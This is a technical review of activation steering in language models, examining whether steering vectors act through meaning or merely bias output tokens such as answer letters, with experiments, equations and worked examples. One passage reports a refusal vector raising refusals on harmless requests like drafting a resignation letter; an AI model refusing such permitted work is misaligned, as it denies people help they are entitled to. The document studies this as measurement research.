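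They computed such gradients for each pair of letters on a sample of training prompts, scaled each to length one, and stacked them as the rows of a matrix $G$. A singular value decomposition, $G = L\Sigma R^{\top}$, finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the gradients they account for. The first $r$ of these directions, the columns of a matrix $U_r$, span the output-sensitive subspace. For $r$ they took the smallest of 2, 4, 8 and 16 that captured at least 90 percent of the squared length of gradients from fresh prompts. It came to 4 for Llama, 8 for Mistral and Gemma, and 16 for Qwen, in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Every steering vector then splits into a part inside the subspace and a perpendicular remainder:

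$$v = v_{\parallel} + v_{\perp}, \qquad v_{\parallel} = U_r U_r^{\top} v.$$

The inside part has 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but keeps 96.3 percent of its letter effect. The remainder has the other 84.6 percent of the squared length and keeps 1.0 percent of the effect. Scaling the remainder up to the length of the whole vector hardly changed its effect.

The 1.0 percent is not very surprising, because the remainder is by construction perpendicular to nearly everything that changes the letter logits to first order. It could matter only through curvature in the later layers, and there is limited room for that, since predictions from the gradients correlated at 0.83 with the measured changes at the strength used. The 15.4 percent is more informative, because a random direction would have less than half a percent of its squared length in so few dimensions. Subtracting average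 states on taboo scenarios from average states on expected ones therefore produced a vector that lies much more in the directions controlling the letter logits than a random vector would.

Gao and colleagues drew random vectors with the same spread as real activations, projected them into the same subspace and scaled them to the length of $v_{\parallel}$. These vectors disturbed the model's answers almost as much as $v_{\parallel}$ did, but their letter effect, measured in probability, was 0.009, compared with 0.207 for $v_{\parallel}$. The letter effect therefore depends on the direction of $v_{\parallel}$ within the subspace. Removing the steering vector's component in the subspace did not uncover a push towards the meaning. The meaning effect was 0.018 for the whole vector and 0.006 for the remainder.

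These results concern the readout and the later layers together. Gao and colleagues also built a comparison vector from the unembedding matrix alone, which comes closer to testing the direct route. They subtracted the source letter's row from the target letter's row and scaled the difference to the length of the steering vector. This vector produced 71 percent of the steering vector's letter effect, while the average gradient, which also takes the later layers into account, produced 194 percent. A vector that encodes nothing about social norms can therefore produce most or all of the effect that this multiple-choice score measures. The comparison doesn't show how the original vector produces its effect, because even the difference between two unembedding rows passes through the last quarter of the layers before reaching the readout.

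### Position and depth

The letter effect depends on computing the vector from states recorded after the model has seen the options. When Gao and colleagues instead recorded the states at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, and added the resulting vector at the usual place, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Rescaling the new vector to the original vector's length did not restore the effect.

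The meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and the vector barely changed the model's answers in any respect, so this method does not produce a cleaner vector. A judgement about the scenario may well be present at that earlier point, but adding the difference of means at the final token does not make the model's answers reflect it.

The balance between letter and meaning effects changes with depth. With all vectors scaled to the same length, the letter effect was 0.065 halfway through the layers, 0.130 at 62.5 percent, 0.215 at 75 percent and 0.160 at 87.5 percent. At the halfway point, the meaning effect was still larger by 0.061. Gao and colleagues took the vectors behind their headline figures from a later layer than many steering experiments use, and added them there too. Braun, for example, steered at layer 13 of 32. A vector from the middle of a model may push less towards letters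 than one would expect from the 96.3 percent figure.

### Where the effect follows meaning

Gao and colleagues found the same preference for letters as with CAA when they repeated the test with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads, chosen because a simple classifier can predict the label from them. In the three models where ITI worked, the letter effect was between 6.26 and 7.34 under every reassignment, and the meaning effect ranged from −3.05 to 1.71.

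The result reverses on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of short descriptions of actions labelled bad, ok or good. With vectors built in the same way, the average meaning effect was positive under all five reassignments, ranging from 0.067 to 0.196 in probability. It exceeded the letter effect each time, which ranged from −0.023 to 0.102. Under one reassignment, however, only two of the four models had a positive meaning effect.

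Gao and colleagues point out that this test differs from the main one in more than the task, including the layer, the strength and the wording of the prompt. It also compares different actions, whereas NormBank compares the same behaviour in different circumstances. The layer could matter a lot. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they used layers at or just before the middle of the model, where meaning also outweighed letters on NormBank. Running Social Chemistry at three quarters of the depth would show whether the task or the layer makes the difference.

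Qwen2.5-7B differs from the other models even at the later layer. In the test with 108 conditions, its meaning effect (2.20) was larger than its symbol effect (1.55), while in Llama, Mistral and Gemma the symbol effect was larger by 0.48 to 1.67. The models split the same way on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect by 1.27 to 3.09 in the other three models, averaged over the reassignments, while in Qwen the meaning effect was larger by 1.97.

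Qwen was also good at MNLI without steering, scoring between 61 and 83 percent depending on the letters, whereas Mistral was close to guessing. Competence at the task can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma scored 64 to 67 percent and had the strongest preference for letters of the four models.

How the vector is built also changes the balance between the meaning and symbol effects. Gao and colleagues built one vector under each of the six letter assignments, averaged the six, and rescaled the average to the original length. Each letter stands for each meaning equally often in the average, so most of the push towards particular letters should cancel. The meaning effect became larger than the symbol effect in Llama and Gemma, and its existing lead grew in Qwen. In Mistral, the symbol effect remained slightly larger. The gain dropped from 4.62 to 1.26 on the usual test, which uses the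 original letters, but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to answer with the written-out label instead of a letter.

A vector that pushes the model towards a concept's meaning may still not control its judgement. If the vector made the model better at judging what is expected, it should help the model rate the chef's cooking as more expected than the engineer's. Gao and colleagues counted how often the model ordered such pairs correctly. Compared with random vectors, the original vector lowered this share by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, and the balanced one lowered it by 0.3 to 0.7. Both vectors move every scenario towards the same label, as would be expected from adding the same vector to every prompt. This changes the model's bias more than its ability to tell expected scenarios from unexpected ones.

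### Multiple choice against free text

The vectors in these tests came from prompts in which each letter had one fixed meaning. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors from the original CAA work did much better, keeping between 94 and 110 percent of their effect in Llama 2-7B-Chat and 13B-Chat. Letters alone therefore can't account for those scores, but this result doesn't establish whether the same vectors change what the models write.

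To find out, Gao and colleagues collected 918 of the models' answers to open-ended questions. Three judge models graded each answer from 0 to 10 for the target behaviour, and the researchers used the median grade. In a sample of 180 answers, the median grades had a correlation of 0.93 with human grades.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 7B and 13B (change in log-odds) | Free text, average of both models (change in grade, 95% interval) |
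|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 and 3.81 | 1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | 2.80 and 3.76 | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 and −0.66 | 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The multiple-choice and free-text results agree only on hallucination, and even there the increase in free text was clear only in the larger model. Refusal rose strongly in multiple choice but not at all in free text, and sycophancy showed the opposite pattern. An experimenter with only the multiple-choice results would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector.

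Only the direction of the changes can be compared between the two columns, because they have different units and the tests used different steering strengths, up to 1 for multiple choice and up to 2 for free text. The choice of models may also have contributed to the refusal result. One of the three judges recorded a change in refusal of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. This could happen if Llama 2's chat models already refused, or already answered, nearly all of these questions without steering.

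Another experiment, in *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the result for refusal is not general. It tested a CAA vector, built from the same kind of multiple-choice items, on harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 to 2, a judge model rated refusal at 0.46 without the vector and 1.36 with it. A vector from multiple-choice data can thus produce refusals in free text when the rating without it leaves room for an increase. The refusal rating also rose on harmless requests, such as drafting a resignation letter, from 0.08 to 0.58. A benchmark with only harmful requests would score the vector as a success without measuring the increase on harmless ones.

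### Concept scores from words alone

Even when the model answers in free text instead of option letters, the vector may merely promote certain words. As a control, Gao and colleagues built a vector from prompts that contained only the phrase "Reference classification label:", one of the labels and "Answer:", with no scenario or options. When the model had to answer with a written-out label, this vector raised the target label's score by 2.62, compared with 2.85 for the vector from real scenarios. In the other answer formats, it raised the score by less than 0.3. A vector derived from the labels alone can therefore produce a large gain on written-out labels.

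In longer texts, the outcome depends on the judge's instructions. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* measures how often a concept such as joy or evil appears in steered text. Its judge prompt accepts any word linked to the concept, "even if it does not make sense", so a list of gloomy words counts as an expression of depression. Steering can produce such lists. When the experimenters steered towards joy at a very high strength, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

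Under the permissive rule, the measured share of evil texts rose, dipped and rose again as the strength of the "evil" vector increased in a small Gemma model. The early rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge model wrongly accepted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of related but different moods, removed most of that rise. But a text can still pass as evil under the stricter prompt just by listing malicious words. One of the prompt's positive examples is a bare list that begins "blood guilt cruel punish", and the instructions allow repetitive wording as long as malice is the dominant meaning.

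The same work compared four judge models and found that the three with instruction training gave similar curves, which shows that the measurement does not depend on the peculiarities of one judge. Their agreement does not prevent word counting, because every judge that correctly applies a permissive rule will reward the same lists of words.

Wang and colleagues wrote their instructions for the judge model to prevent this. Their vectors replace one word with a related one, for example "treasury" with "bank", and the judge compares the steered continuation with the unsteered one. They instruct it not to reward a text "merely for mentioning the target word once" and to look for a genuine change of meaning. The judge then scores overall success as 0, 1 or 2.

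Wang and colleagues compared two ways of building the steering vector. One takes the difference between the model's mid-layer states on two lists of clues, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The other subtracts one word's input embedding, the vector that the model looks up before its first layer, from the other's. They added each vector at the same layer and with the same length. On sentences that called for the target word, the vector from clues scored 1.28 on average and the vector from embeddings scored 0.43. The vector from clues raised perplexity by 0.19, and the vector from embeddings raised it by 2.17.

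The examples show what the instruction is for. After "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model wrote "treasury". The vector from clues produced "bank for safekeeping". The vector from embeddings produced "bank of the river" and then a description of a rising flood. In another case it produced "guilt" as intended, but the text went on about shame, the word that "guilt" was supposed to replace. A program that searched for the target word would have passed all three steered texts.

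The embedding vector's low score is therefore consistent with a strict judge giving no credit for bare words. But it doesn't show how many points a lenient judge would have added, because the muddled texts are also less fluent, and the strict judge penalises that too. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 87 percent of 200 texts, but Wang and colleagues merged grades 1 and 2 into "success" for this comparison. A text with the right word in a muddled context would typically deserve a 1, so the agreement rate is little evidence of whether the judge can tell such a text from a clean one.

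The AxBench score lies between the permissive and the strict approach, since it gives no credit for gibberish but may reward a stray mention of the concept in an otherwise sound answer. A more direct test would be to delete the concept's own vocabulary from the steered text and have the judge grade what remains. If steering has made a review more favourable, it should still read as favourable without "wonderful" and "superb", because of what it describes and recommends. If the grade drops sharply, the original grade depended largely on the deleted words.

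### Averages and single answers

A steering score is an average over many prompts, so it can be positive even when the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on many of them. Tan and colleagues reported this in 2024 in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The same year, Pres and colleagues argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* for explicit baselines and tests that resemble real use.

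In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 500 questions for each vector. On about a third of all questions, steering lowered the log-odds of the desired answer. The share ranged from 3 percent for the most steerable behaviours to 50 percent for the least steerable.

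They also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven raised the average score, and none was clearly better than the others. But the vectors for a single behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.) Two vectors with little in common can therefore score about the same, which makes it hard to argue from the score that either is the model's direction for the behaviour.

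Two properties of the training data predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is agreement among the pairs: steering worked better when the differences between the positive and negative states of individual pairs pointed the same way as their average. The other is separation along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues projected the states onto the line through the two averages and computed

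$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the projected positive and negative states and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations. With a high $d'$ the two groups hardly overlap, and steering tends to have larger effects and fewer reversals. Both properties can be computed before anyone steers the model.

In the master's thesis on these experiments, Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but they come from one model and one answer format. Braun and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model does represent the behaviour along a single direction but the training data fail to isolate that behaviour, which would fit the correlations too.

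A push towards one answer letter would also produce reversals. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 1 on every question because of the answer's meaning, and also raises the log-odds of A over B by 1.5 regardless of meaning. The total change is +2.5 when the desired answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. The average over a balanced set is +1, even though half of the questions move the wrong way. Without the effect of meaning, the average would be zero and half of the questions would still move the wrong way, as happens with the least steerable behaviours. Random variation between questions would produce the same share of reversals, so the share alone doesn't identify the cause.

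The NormBank results make the letter explanation plausible for at least some reversals. Under the reassigned letters, the letter effect had the expected sign in 94 to 98 percent of pairs, and few of the 36 behaviours are nearly that consistent. The comparison is only suggestive because the models, layers and tasks differ. Counting reversals separately for questions where the desired answer is A and questions where it is B would test the explanation on the 36 behaviours themselves. If nearly all the reversals occur when the desired answer is one particular letter, the vector is pushing towards the other letter.

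## When is steering only a bias on output tokens?

A push towards one answer letter is the simplest kind of output bias, because it raises one token's logit by the same amount whatever the question. When a vector is added in the middle of a model, careful experiments are needed to measure how much of its effect is this kind of bias. For some methods, the answer is clear from their construction, because they change the output directly and no later layer responds. These methods show how much a change at the output can achieve on its own.

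### A vector after the last layer

When an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ after the last layer, $D$ is zero. Leaving the normalisation aside, the new logits are

$$z' = W_U(h_L + \alpha v) = z + \alpha W_U v.$$

As with the two answer letters, the difference between two tokens' logits changes by $\alpha (w_a - w_b)\cdot v$, so the odds of token $a$ against token $b$ become

$$\frac{P'(a)}{P'(b)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\; e^{\alpha (w_a - w_b)\cdot v}.$$

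The last factor is the same for every prompt, but the change in a token's probability depends on its starting probability. If the factor is 5 times larger for "great" than for every other word, a probability of 30 percent becomes 68 percent, while one in a million becomes only about five in a million. A constant bias therefore has visible effects mainly where the token was already fairly likely.

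The final normalisation complicates this slightly. In its common form, it divides the state by its root mean square, $r$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If $g$ is the list of these weights, $\odot$ is multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and $r'$ is the root mean square of the steered state, then

$$z' = \frac{r}{r'}\,z + \frac{\alpha}{r'}\,W_U (g \odot v).$$

The second term favours the same tokens in the same order for every prompt, but its size varies with $r'$. The first term shows how much a long vector shrinks the gaps between the model's original logits. If $r'$ is twice $r$, a gap of 4 between two logits becomes 2, and the corresponding odds fall from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1 before the bias is added. Strong steering can therefore damage a text at the last step by weakening the effect of what the model computed from the prompt.

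### Controlling sentiment at the output

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* that adding a fixed vector to the final state gives each word a fixed logit bias. They compare this to a blacklist that discourages words without banning them, and test such a "soft blacklist" as a baseline for their own method. The soft blacklist learns one offset for each token in the vocabulary and adds these offsets to the logits at every step. It is more flexible than a vector added after the last layer, where each token's offset must equal the dot product of the vector with that token's row of $W_U$. Normalisation aside, a well-trained soft blacklist should therefore do at least as well as any such vector.

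DExperts also works on the logits, but its offsets change with the prompt. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. At each step, all three models process the text so far, and the method adds the difference between the two fine-tuned models' logits, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the logits of the original model. In terms of probabilities, this gives

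$$\tilde{P}(z) \propto P(z)\left(\frac{P^{+}(z)}{P^{-}(z)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ come from the positive and negative models. If the positive model considers a word twice as likely as the negative model does, the word's weight is multiplied by $2^{\alpha}$, which is about 9 at the strength of 3.2 that they used.

Before adding the difference, Liu and colleagues discard the tokens that are least likely under the original model, so the method can only choose among continuations that were already plausible. It doesn't need access to the original model's internal state, so they could use it to reduce toxic text from a version of GPT-3 that exposed only its 100 most probable tokens at each step.

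LM-Steer, the method of Han and colleagues, changes the output word vectors. It replaces each vector $e$ with $(I + \epsilon W)e$, where $W$ is a learned matrix and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. If $c$ is the normalised final state, the token's logit changes from $c^{\top}e$ to

$$c^{\top}e + \epsilon\,c^{\top}We.$$

The added term depends on $c$, so LM-Steer can favour different words in different contexts. To express positive sentiment, "The acting was" should continue with "great", but "The film was anything but" should continue with "dull". A fixed bias towards "great" helps in the first sentence and hurts in the second. LM-Steer could help in both if the two final states differ in a way that lets $W$ produce a suitable bias for each.

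Han and colleagues prove that a transformation of this kind can turn any distribution over texts of limited length into any other. But their proof constructs a language model for the purpose, so it reveals little about what $W$ can do in an existing model. They acknowledge that the method suits properties of wording and would struggle with syntax or with persuasion that requires reasoning. When they trained it to reduce toxicity, the directions that $W$ affected most corresponded to lists of insults such as "stupid" and "idiot".

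The table shows the share of GPT-2 Large's continuations that are positive when each method steers towards positive text, using the sentiment prompts that Liu and colleagues collected.

| Method | What it adds to the logits | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Soft blacklist | A fixed offset for each token | 86.4% | 25.6% | 99.5 |
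| DExperts | The difference between two fine-tuned models' logits | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| LM-Steer | A term that depends on the final state | 90.7% | 41.2% | 41.2 |

The perplexities of DExperts and LM-Steer may not be comparable, because Liu and colleagues measured theirs with GPT-2 XL and Han and colleagues describe using GPT-2 Large.

LM-Steer and DExperts both score above 90 percent on neutral prompts without changing how the model's layers process a given text, so a similar score for a steering vector does not necessarily involve the later layers. The soft blacklist is a fairer comparison for a fixed vector because its offsets are also fixed, while those of the other two methods vary with the context. It is therefore closer to what a fixed vector can do by the direct route. It raised the neutral score by 36 points, but it more than tripled perplexity and did worst of the three on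 negative prompts.

If a vector from a middle layer clearly beat a fixed bias on negative prompts without ruining fluency, that would be some evidence that the later layers contribute to the effect, provided the bias was well trained. Some of the baselines in this comparison are unconvincing. LoRA, which changes weights inside the model, scored only 27 percent on neutral prompts when trained towards positive text, far below the unsteered model. That looks more like a failed training run than a limit of LoRA.

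The gap between a fixed bias and a context-dependent one also varies with the property being steered. For toxicity, Han and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged these scores across prompts. The soft blacklist scored 0.27, close to LM-Steer's 0.25, compared with 0.53 without steering. Avoiding particular words may do more to prevent toxic text than including particular words does to make text favourable.

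### How one token changes the rest of the text

An output bias can affect more than the choice of words, because all the model's layers process each chosen token once it joins the text. Sinii and colleagues found a large effect in mathematics when they trained one vector at a time, each at a single layer, with a reward for correct answers. Without a vector, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's sampled answers averaged 14.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Retraining all the weights raised the average to 43.8 percent, and a single vector after the last of the model's 28 layers raised it to 29.4 percent, about half of the gain.

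To see what this vector did, they multiplied it by the unembedding matrix. The best match was the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. They then compared next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. The probability of "To" increased the most, and the increase was concentrated at the first token of the answer. The vector is present at every position, but "To" is a plausible next token mainly at the start.

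As a check, they appended "To" to each prompt and ran the model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The rise was similar whether they sampled the answers or always took the most probable token, so less randomness in the first token doesn't fully explain it.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Changing only the first token's probabilities changes how often the model begins an answer in each way. Suppose that answers beginning with "To" are correct 50 percent of the time and all other answers 20 percent. If a bias raises the share of answers that begin with "To" from 10 to 90 percent, overall accuracy rises from 23 to 47 percent, although the model is no better at continuing either kind of answer. A plausible reason that real answers beginning with "To"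 are correct more often is that the word tends to introduce a statement of the goal and a first step, as in "To find the area, we".

The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last-layer vector raised the average from 11.7 to 14.7 percent, compared with 26.4 percent for retraining, and it matched no single token closely. It mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the answer. Appending "Step" to the prompt also helped, and it worked better than the vector when the model always took the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector keeps affecting the output at later positions, where it does harm.

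The same mechanism could work for sentiment. Once a model has written "I loved", its unsteered layers will probably produce a favourable review, with reasons and a high star rating. The review could still read as favourable after an experimenter deletes every word of praise, so passing that test would not rule out an output bias on the first few words. Comparisons of internal states can also mislead, because if the steered and unsteered models write different texts, their states will differ at every layer, even when the vector acts only at the readout. An experimenter can avoid this by running both models on the same fixed text.

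### Vectors one or more layers earlier

Vectors at earlier layers of the Qwen model did better than the one after the last layer. Apart from two weak layers near the end, every position gave an average of between 35 and 40 percent. (The weak ones, layers 23 and 24, reached only 21 percent, which Sinii and colleagues traced to the normalisation at the input of layer 25.)

They then measured the average change that each vector caused in the final state. The changes from any two of the earlier layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the change from the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. Vectors trained at many different depths thus shifted the final state in much the same average direction, which was unlike the direction learned when only the readout was available.

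The accuracies suggest that the earlier vectors do more than add one fixed bias to the final state. Training could have placed their shared average change after the last layer as a vector, but the vector it found there reached only 29.4 percent. If that was close to the best possible, the earlier vectors' further 6 to 11 points require changes that vary with the context. The measured changes did vary, since for vectors from the middle of the model, the change at an individual token had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the average change.

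Even one layer of processing can change a steering vector's effect. When Sinii and colleagues took the vector trained for the second-to-last layer and added it after the last layer instead, its effect became similar to that of the last-layer vector. When only the feed-forward part of the last layer processed it, and not the attention part, it kept more than half of its full gain. Besides promoting "To", this vector promoted the characters that open a Python comment and made the model write "calculations" instead of "solution". Sinii and colleagues suggest that this change of wording may discourage the model from ending its answer too early. Because only one layer remained, they could trace these contributions part by part, which is much harder for a vector in the middle of a model.

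### A theory of steering as a token bias

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses the case where steering is only a bias on output tokens. In its simplified model, each context has its own vector $h$, which a matrix $W$ turns into logits with no intermediate layers and no normalisation. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and a token is more likely after contexts of its own concept than after others. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

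Because the logits are linear in $h$, applying $W$ to a difference-of-means vector gives the average logits on the positive contexts minus the average logits on the negative ones. Logits equal log-probabilities up to a constant for each context, and softmax ignores such constants. What matters for each token $z$ is therefore

$$M(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{+}\log p(z \mid c) - \operatorname{mean}_{-}\log p(z \mid c),$$

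where the averages run over the positive and negative contexts $c$. With steering, the probability of $z$ becomes

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

This has the same form as the DExperts formula, with averages over the training texts in place of the two fine-tuned models. Unlike the corresponding term in DExperts, $M(z)$ is the same for every prompt.

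As an example, suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with unsteered probabilities of 10 percent for "great", 30 percent for "good" and 60 percent for "dull". Suppose also that $M$ is 2, 1 and −1 for these words, respectively. At $\alpha = 1$, the numerators are $0.1e^{2} \approx 0.74$, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.6e^{-1} \approx 0.22$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.78, gives the second row of the table.

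| Strength $\alpha$ | "great" ($M = 2$) | "good" ($M = 1$) | "dull" ($M = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 2 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 0.1% |

The probability of "good" first rises and then falls, although steering always raises its logit. A token's probability grows only while its $M$ is above the probability-weighted average of $M$, and this average rises as steering shifts probability towards "great". The average reaches 1, the $M$ of "good", at a strength of about 0.83, where the probability of "good" peaks at 47 percent.

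The theory predicts such a rise and fall for most tokens, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier than those inside it. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. The theory also predicts that the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as $\alpha$ grows, and that the model's prediction error on ordinary text increases with $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small.

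The experimenters tested these predictions on twelve concepts and eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to a Qwen model with 8 billion. The rise and fall appeared across models and concepts, though the experimenters plotted only the eight tokens most probable at a very high strength. The prediction error, which they measured on a million tokens of web text, had the expected U shape around zero in every model.

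Other predictions held less well:

- When they steered at early layers, the tokens that rose and fell or became dominant were less often related to the concept.
- The share of texts that expressed the concept followed an S-shaped curve in more cases than not, but there were clear exceptions. In some of them a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the text broke down.
- The tokens that dominated at high strength were those with extreme values of $M$ when the vector was added at the final layer, but generally not when it was added at intermediate layers.

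The successful predictions do not show that steering in real models works by the direct route. For small $\alpha$, the logits change roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ whichever route the effect takes. The same exponential formula then applies, with $M(z)$ replaced by a slope that includes the later layers' response and varies with the prompt. The probabilities of most tokens would still rise and fall. The U shape is even less specific to the direct route. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its prediction error, so a small change in any direction raises the error roughly in proportion to the square of the change's size.

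The mismatch at intermediate layers can be explained, but the explanation does not settle the question either. At the final layer, if we ignore normalisation, applying the unembedding matrix to the vector gives the difference in average logits. At an intermediate layer, the states are not yet in the form that the readout converts into predictions, so the same calculation need not give $M$.

One further result applies to real transformers with all their layers. Each layer normalises its input before processing it, so what it adds to the residual stream stays bounded however long the steering vector is. The term $\alpha v$, by contrast, grows without limit. If the experimenter adds the vector at every token of the prompt and keeps raising $\alpha$, the final state points more and more in the direction of $v$, and the logits approach

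$$z' \to W_U\,N(v).$$

At extreme steering strength, the prompt no longer has any influence. Consistent with this, the measured prediction error stopped rising at high strengths. At a strength of 200, the most probable tokens for a mathematics vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean", and those for a medical vector included "cardiovascular". A vector that depends on the later layers at moderate strength thus becomes a pure output bias at extreme strength. An experimenter who steers too hard may find a direct effect on the output tokens that contributed little at normal strengths.

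## What is orthogonality to the unembedding, and can a steering vector have it?

An experimenter could rule out a direct effect on output tokens by steering with a vector that the unembedding matrix doesn't read at all. Normalisation aside, such a vector would change no logit if the experimenter added it after the last layer. Any effect it had from an earlier layer would have to come from the layers in between. In symbols, a steering vector $v$ is orthogonal to the unembedding if

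$$W_U v = 0.$$

In practice, only the zero vector is likely to meet this condition. Experimenters therefore use weaker conditions, most of which still allow the vector some direct effect on the logits.

### Why no vector is orthogonal to every token

The product $W_U v$ lists the dot product of $v$ with every token's row, so the condition amounts to one equation per token, $w_t \cdot v = 0$. Each equation takes one dimension away from the space in which $v$ can lie, unless it already follows from the others. Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, so 2,304 independent rows, fewer than 1 percent of the total, are enough to leave only the zero vector. In general, the solutions form a space called the null space, whose dimension is

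$$d - \operatorname{rank}(W_U),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the rank is the number of independent rows. If the rank equals $d$, the matrix has full column rank and the null space contains only zero.

A large vocabulary does not guarantee full column rank. Suppose a toy model has three dimensions and three words: "good" with the row (1, 0, 0), "bad" with (−1, 0, 0) and "excellent" with (0.8, 0.6, 0). It has as many words as dimensions, but the third coordinate is zero in every row, so adding the vector (0, 0, 1) changes no logit. A fourth word with the row (0, 0.5, 0.5) would give the matrix full column rank.

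*The Depth of Deception Steering* (Gupta, 2026), a theoretical manuscript about steering vectors for honesty, argues that real unembedding matrices have full column rank. Training starts from random rows, which are independent with probability one, and could make them exactly dependent only by coincidence.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so $v$ only needs to satisfy $w_t \cdot v = c$ for every token. The rank argument still applies, because the differences between rows normally span all the dimensions too. But if all rows share a large common component, a vector along it has a large dot product with every row and changes no probability. An experimenter should therefore measure how much the logit changes differ between tokens.

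### Removing a chosen set of tokens

Token-set projection makes $v$ orthogonal only to the rows of a chosen set of tokens. The experimenter stacks these rows in a matrix $A$ and subtracts the part of $v$ that lies in their span:

$$v_\perp = v - A^{+}A\,v,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. Gupta proves that $v_\perp$ is the closest vector to $v$ that has no direct effect on any token in the set. A nonzero result is possible only if the rows leave some dimensions free, which fewer than $d$ tokens always do.

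In the toy model, let $v = (2, 1, 1)$ and let the set consist of "good" and "bad". Their unembedding rows span only the first coordinate axis, so projecting out that span leaves $(0, 1, 1)$.

| Word | Row | Logit change from (2, 1, 1) | Logit change from (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| bad | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| excellent | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Projection reduces the push towards "excellent" but does not remove it, because most, but not all, of the row for "excellent" lies along the row for "good". If these three words are the only ones and start out equally likely, the projected vector raises "excellent" from 33 to 48 percent by the direct route alone. It leaves the logits of "good" and "bad" unchanged, but their probabilities fall to 26 percent each because probabilities must sum to one.

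Adding "excellent" to the set leaves (0, 0, 1), which doesn't change the logits of any of the three words. The experimenter has to remove the whole span at once to get this result. Subtracting the component along "good" and then the component along "excellent" gives (−0.48, 0.64, 1), which lowers the logit of "good" by 0.48, because the second subtraction reintroduces a component along "good".

The result depends on which tokens are in the set. Gupta describes three ways to choose them: a hand-made list, the tokens whose probability differs most between two kinds of text, and the tokens a trained classifier weights most heavily. A hand-made list can easily miss variants, since "queen" and "Queen" are separate tokens with separate rows. Some words have no row of their own. For example, Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so a projection could remove only those pieces, which other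 words also use.

### Differences and singular directions

A weaker condition is that $v$ changes the logits of "good" and "bad" by the same amount. To meet it, the experimenter removes only the direction $w_{\text{good}} - w_{\text{bad}}$ from $v$. In the toy model this also leaves (0, 1, 1), because the two rows are exact opposites. If the row for "bad" were (0, 0, 1) instead, the projection would leave (1.5, 1, 1.5), which raises both logits by 1.5. The odds between the two words would stay the same, but both would become more likely relative to every word whose logit rises by less than 1.5.

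Gupta extends this to lists of words by removing the vector's component along the difference between the average honest unembedding row and the average deceptive one. The resulting vector can still directly raise the logit of one honest word, as long as it lowers others enough to keep the difference between the average honest and deceptive logits unchanged.

Experimenters can also remove directions without naming any tokens. A singular value decomposition writes the effect of the unembedding as

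$$W_U v = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(r_i \cdot v)\,u_i,$$

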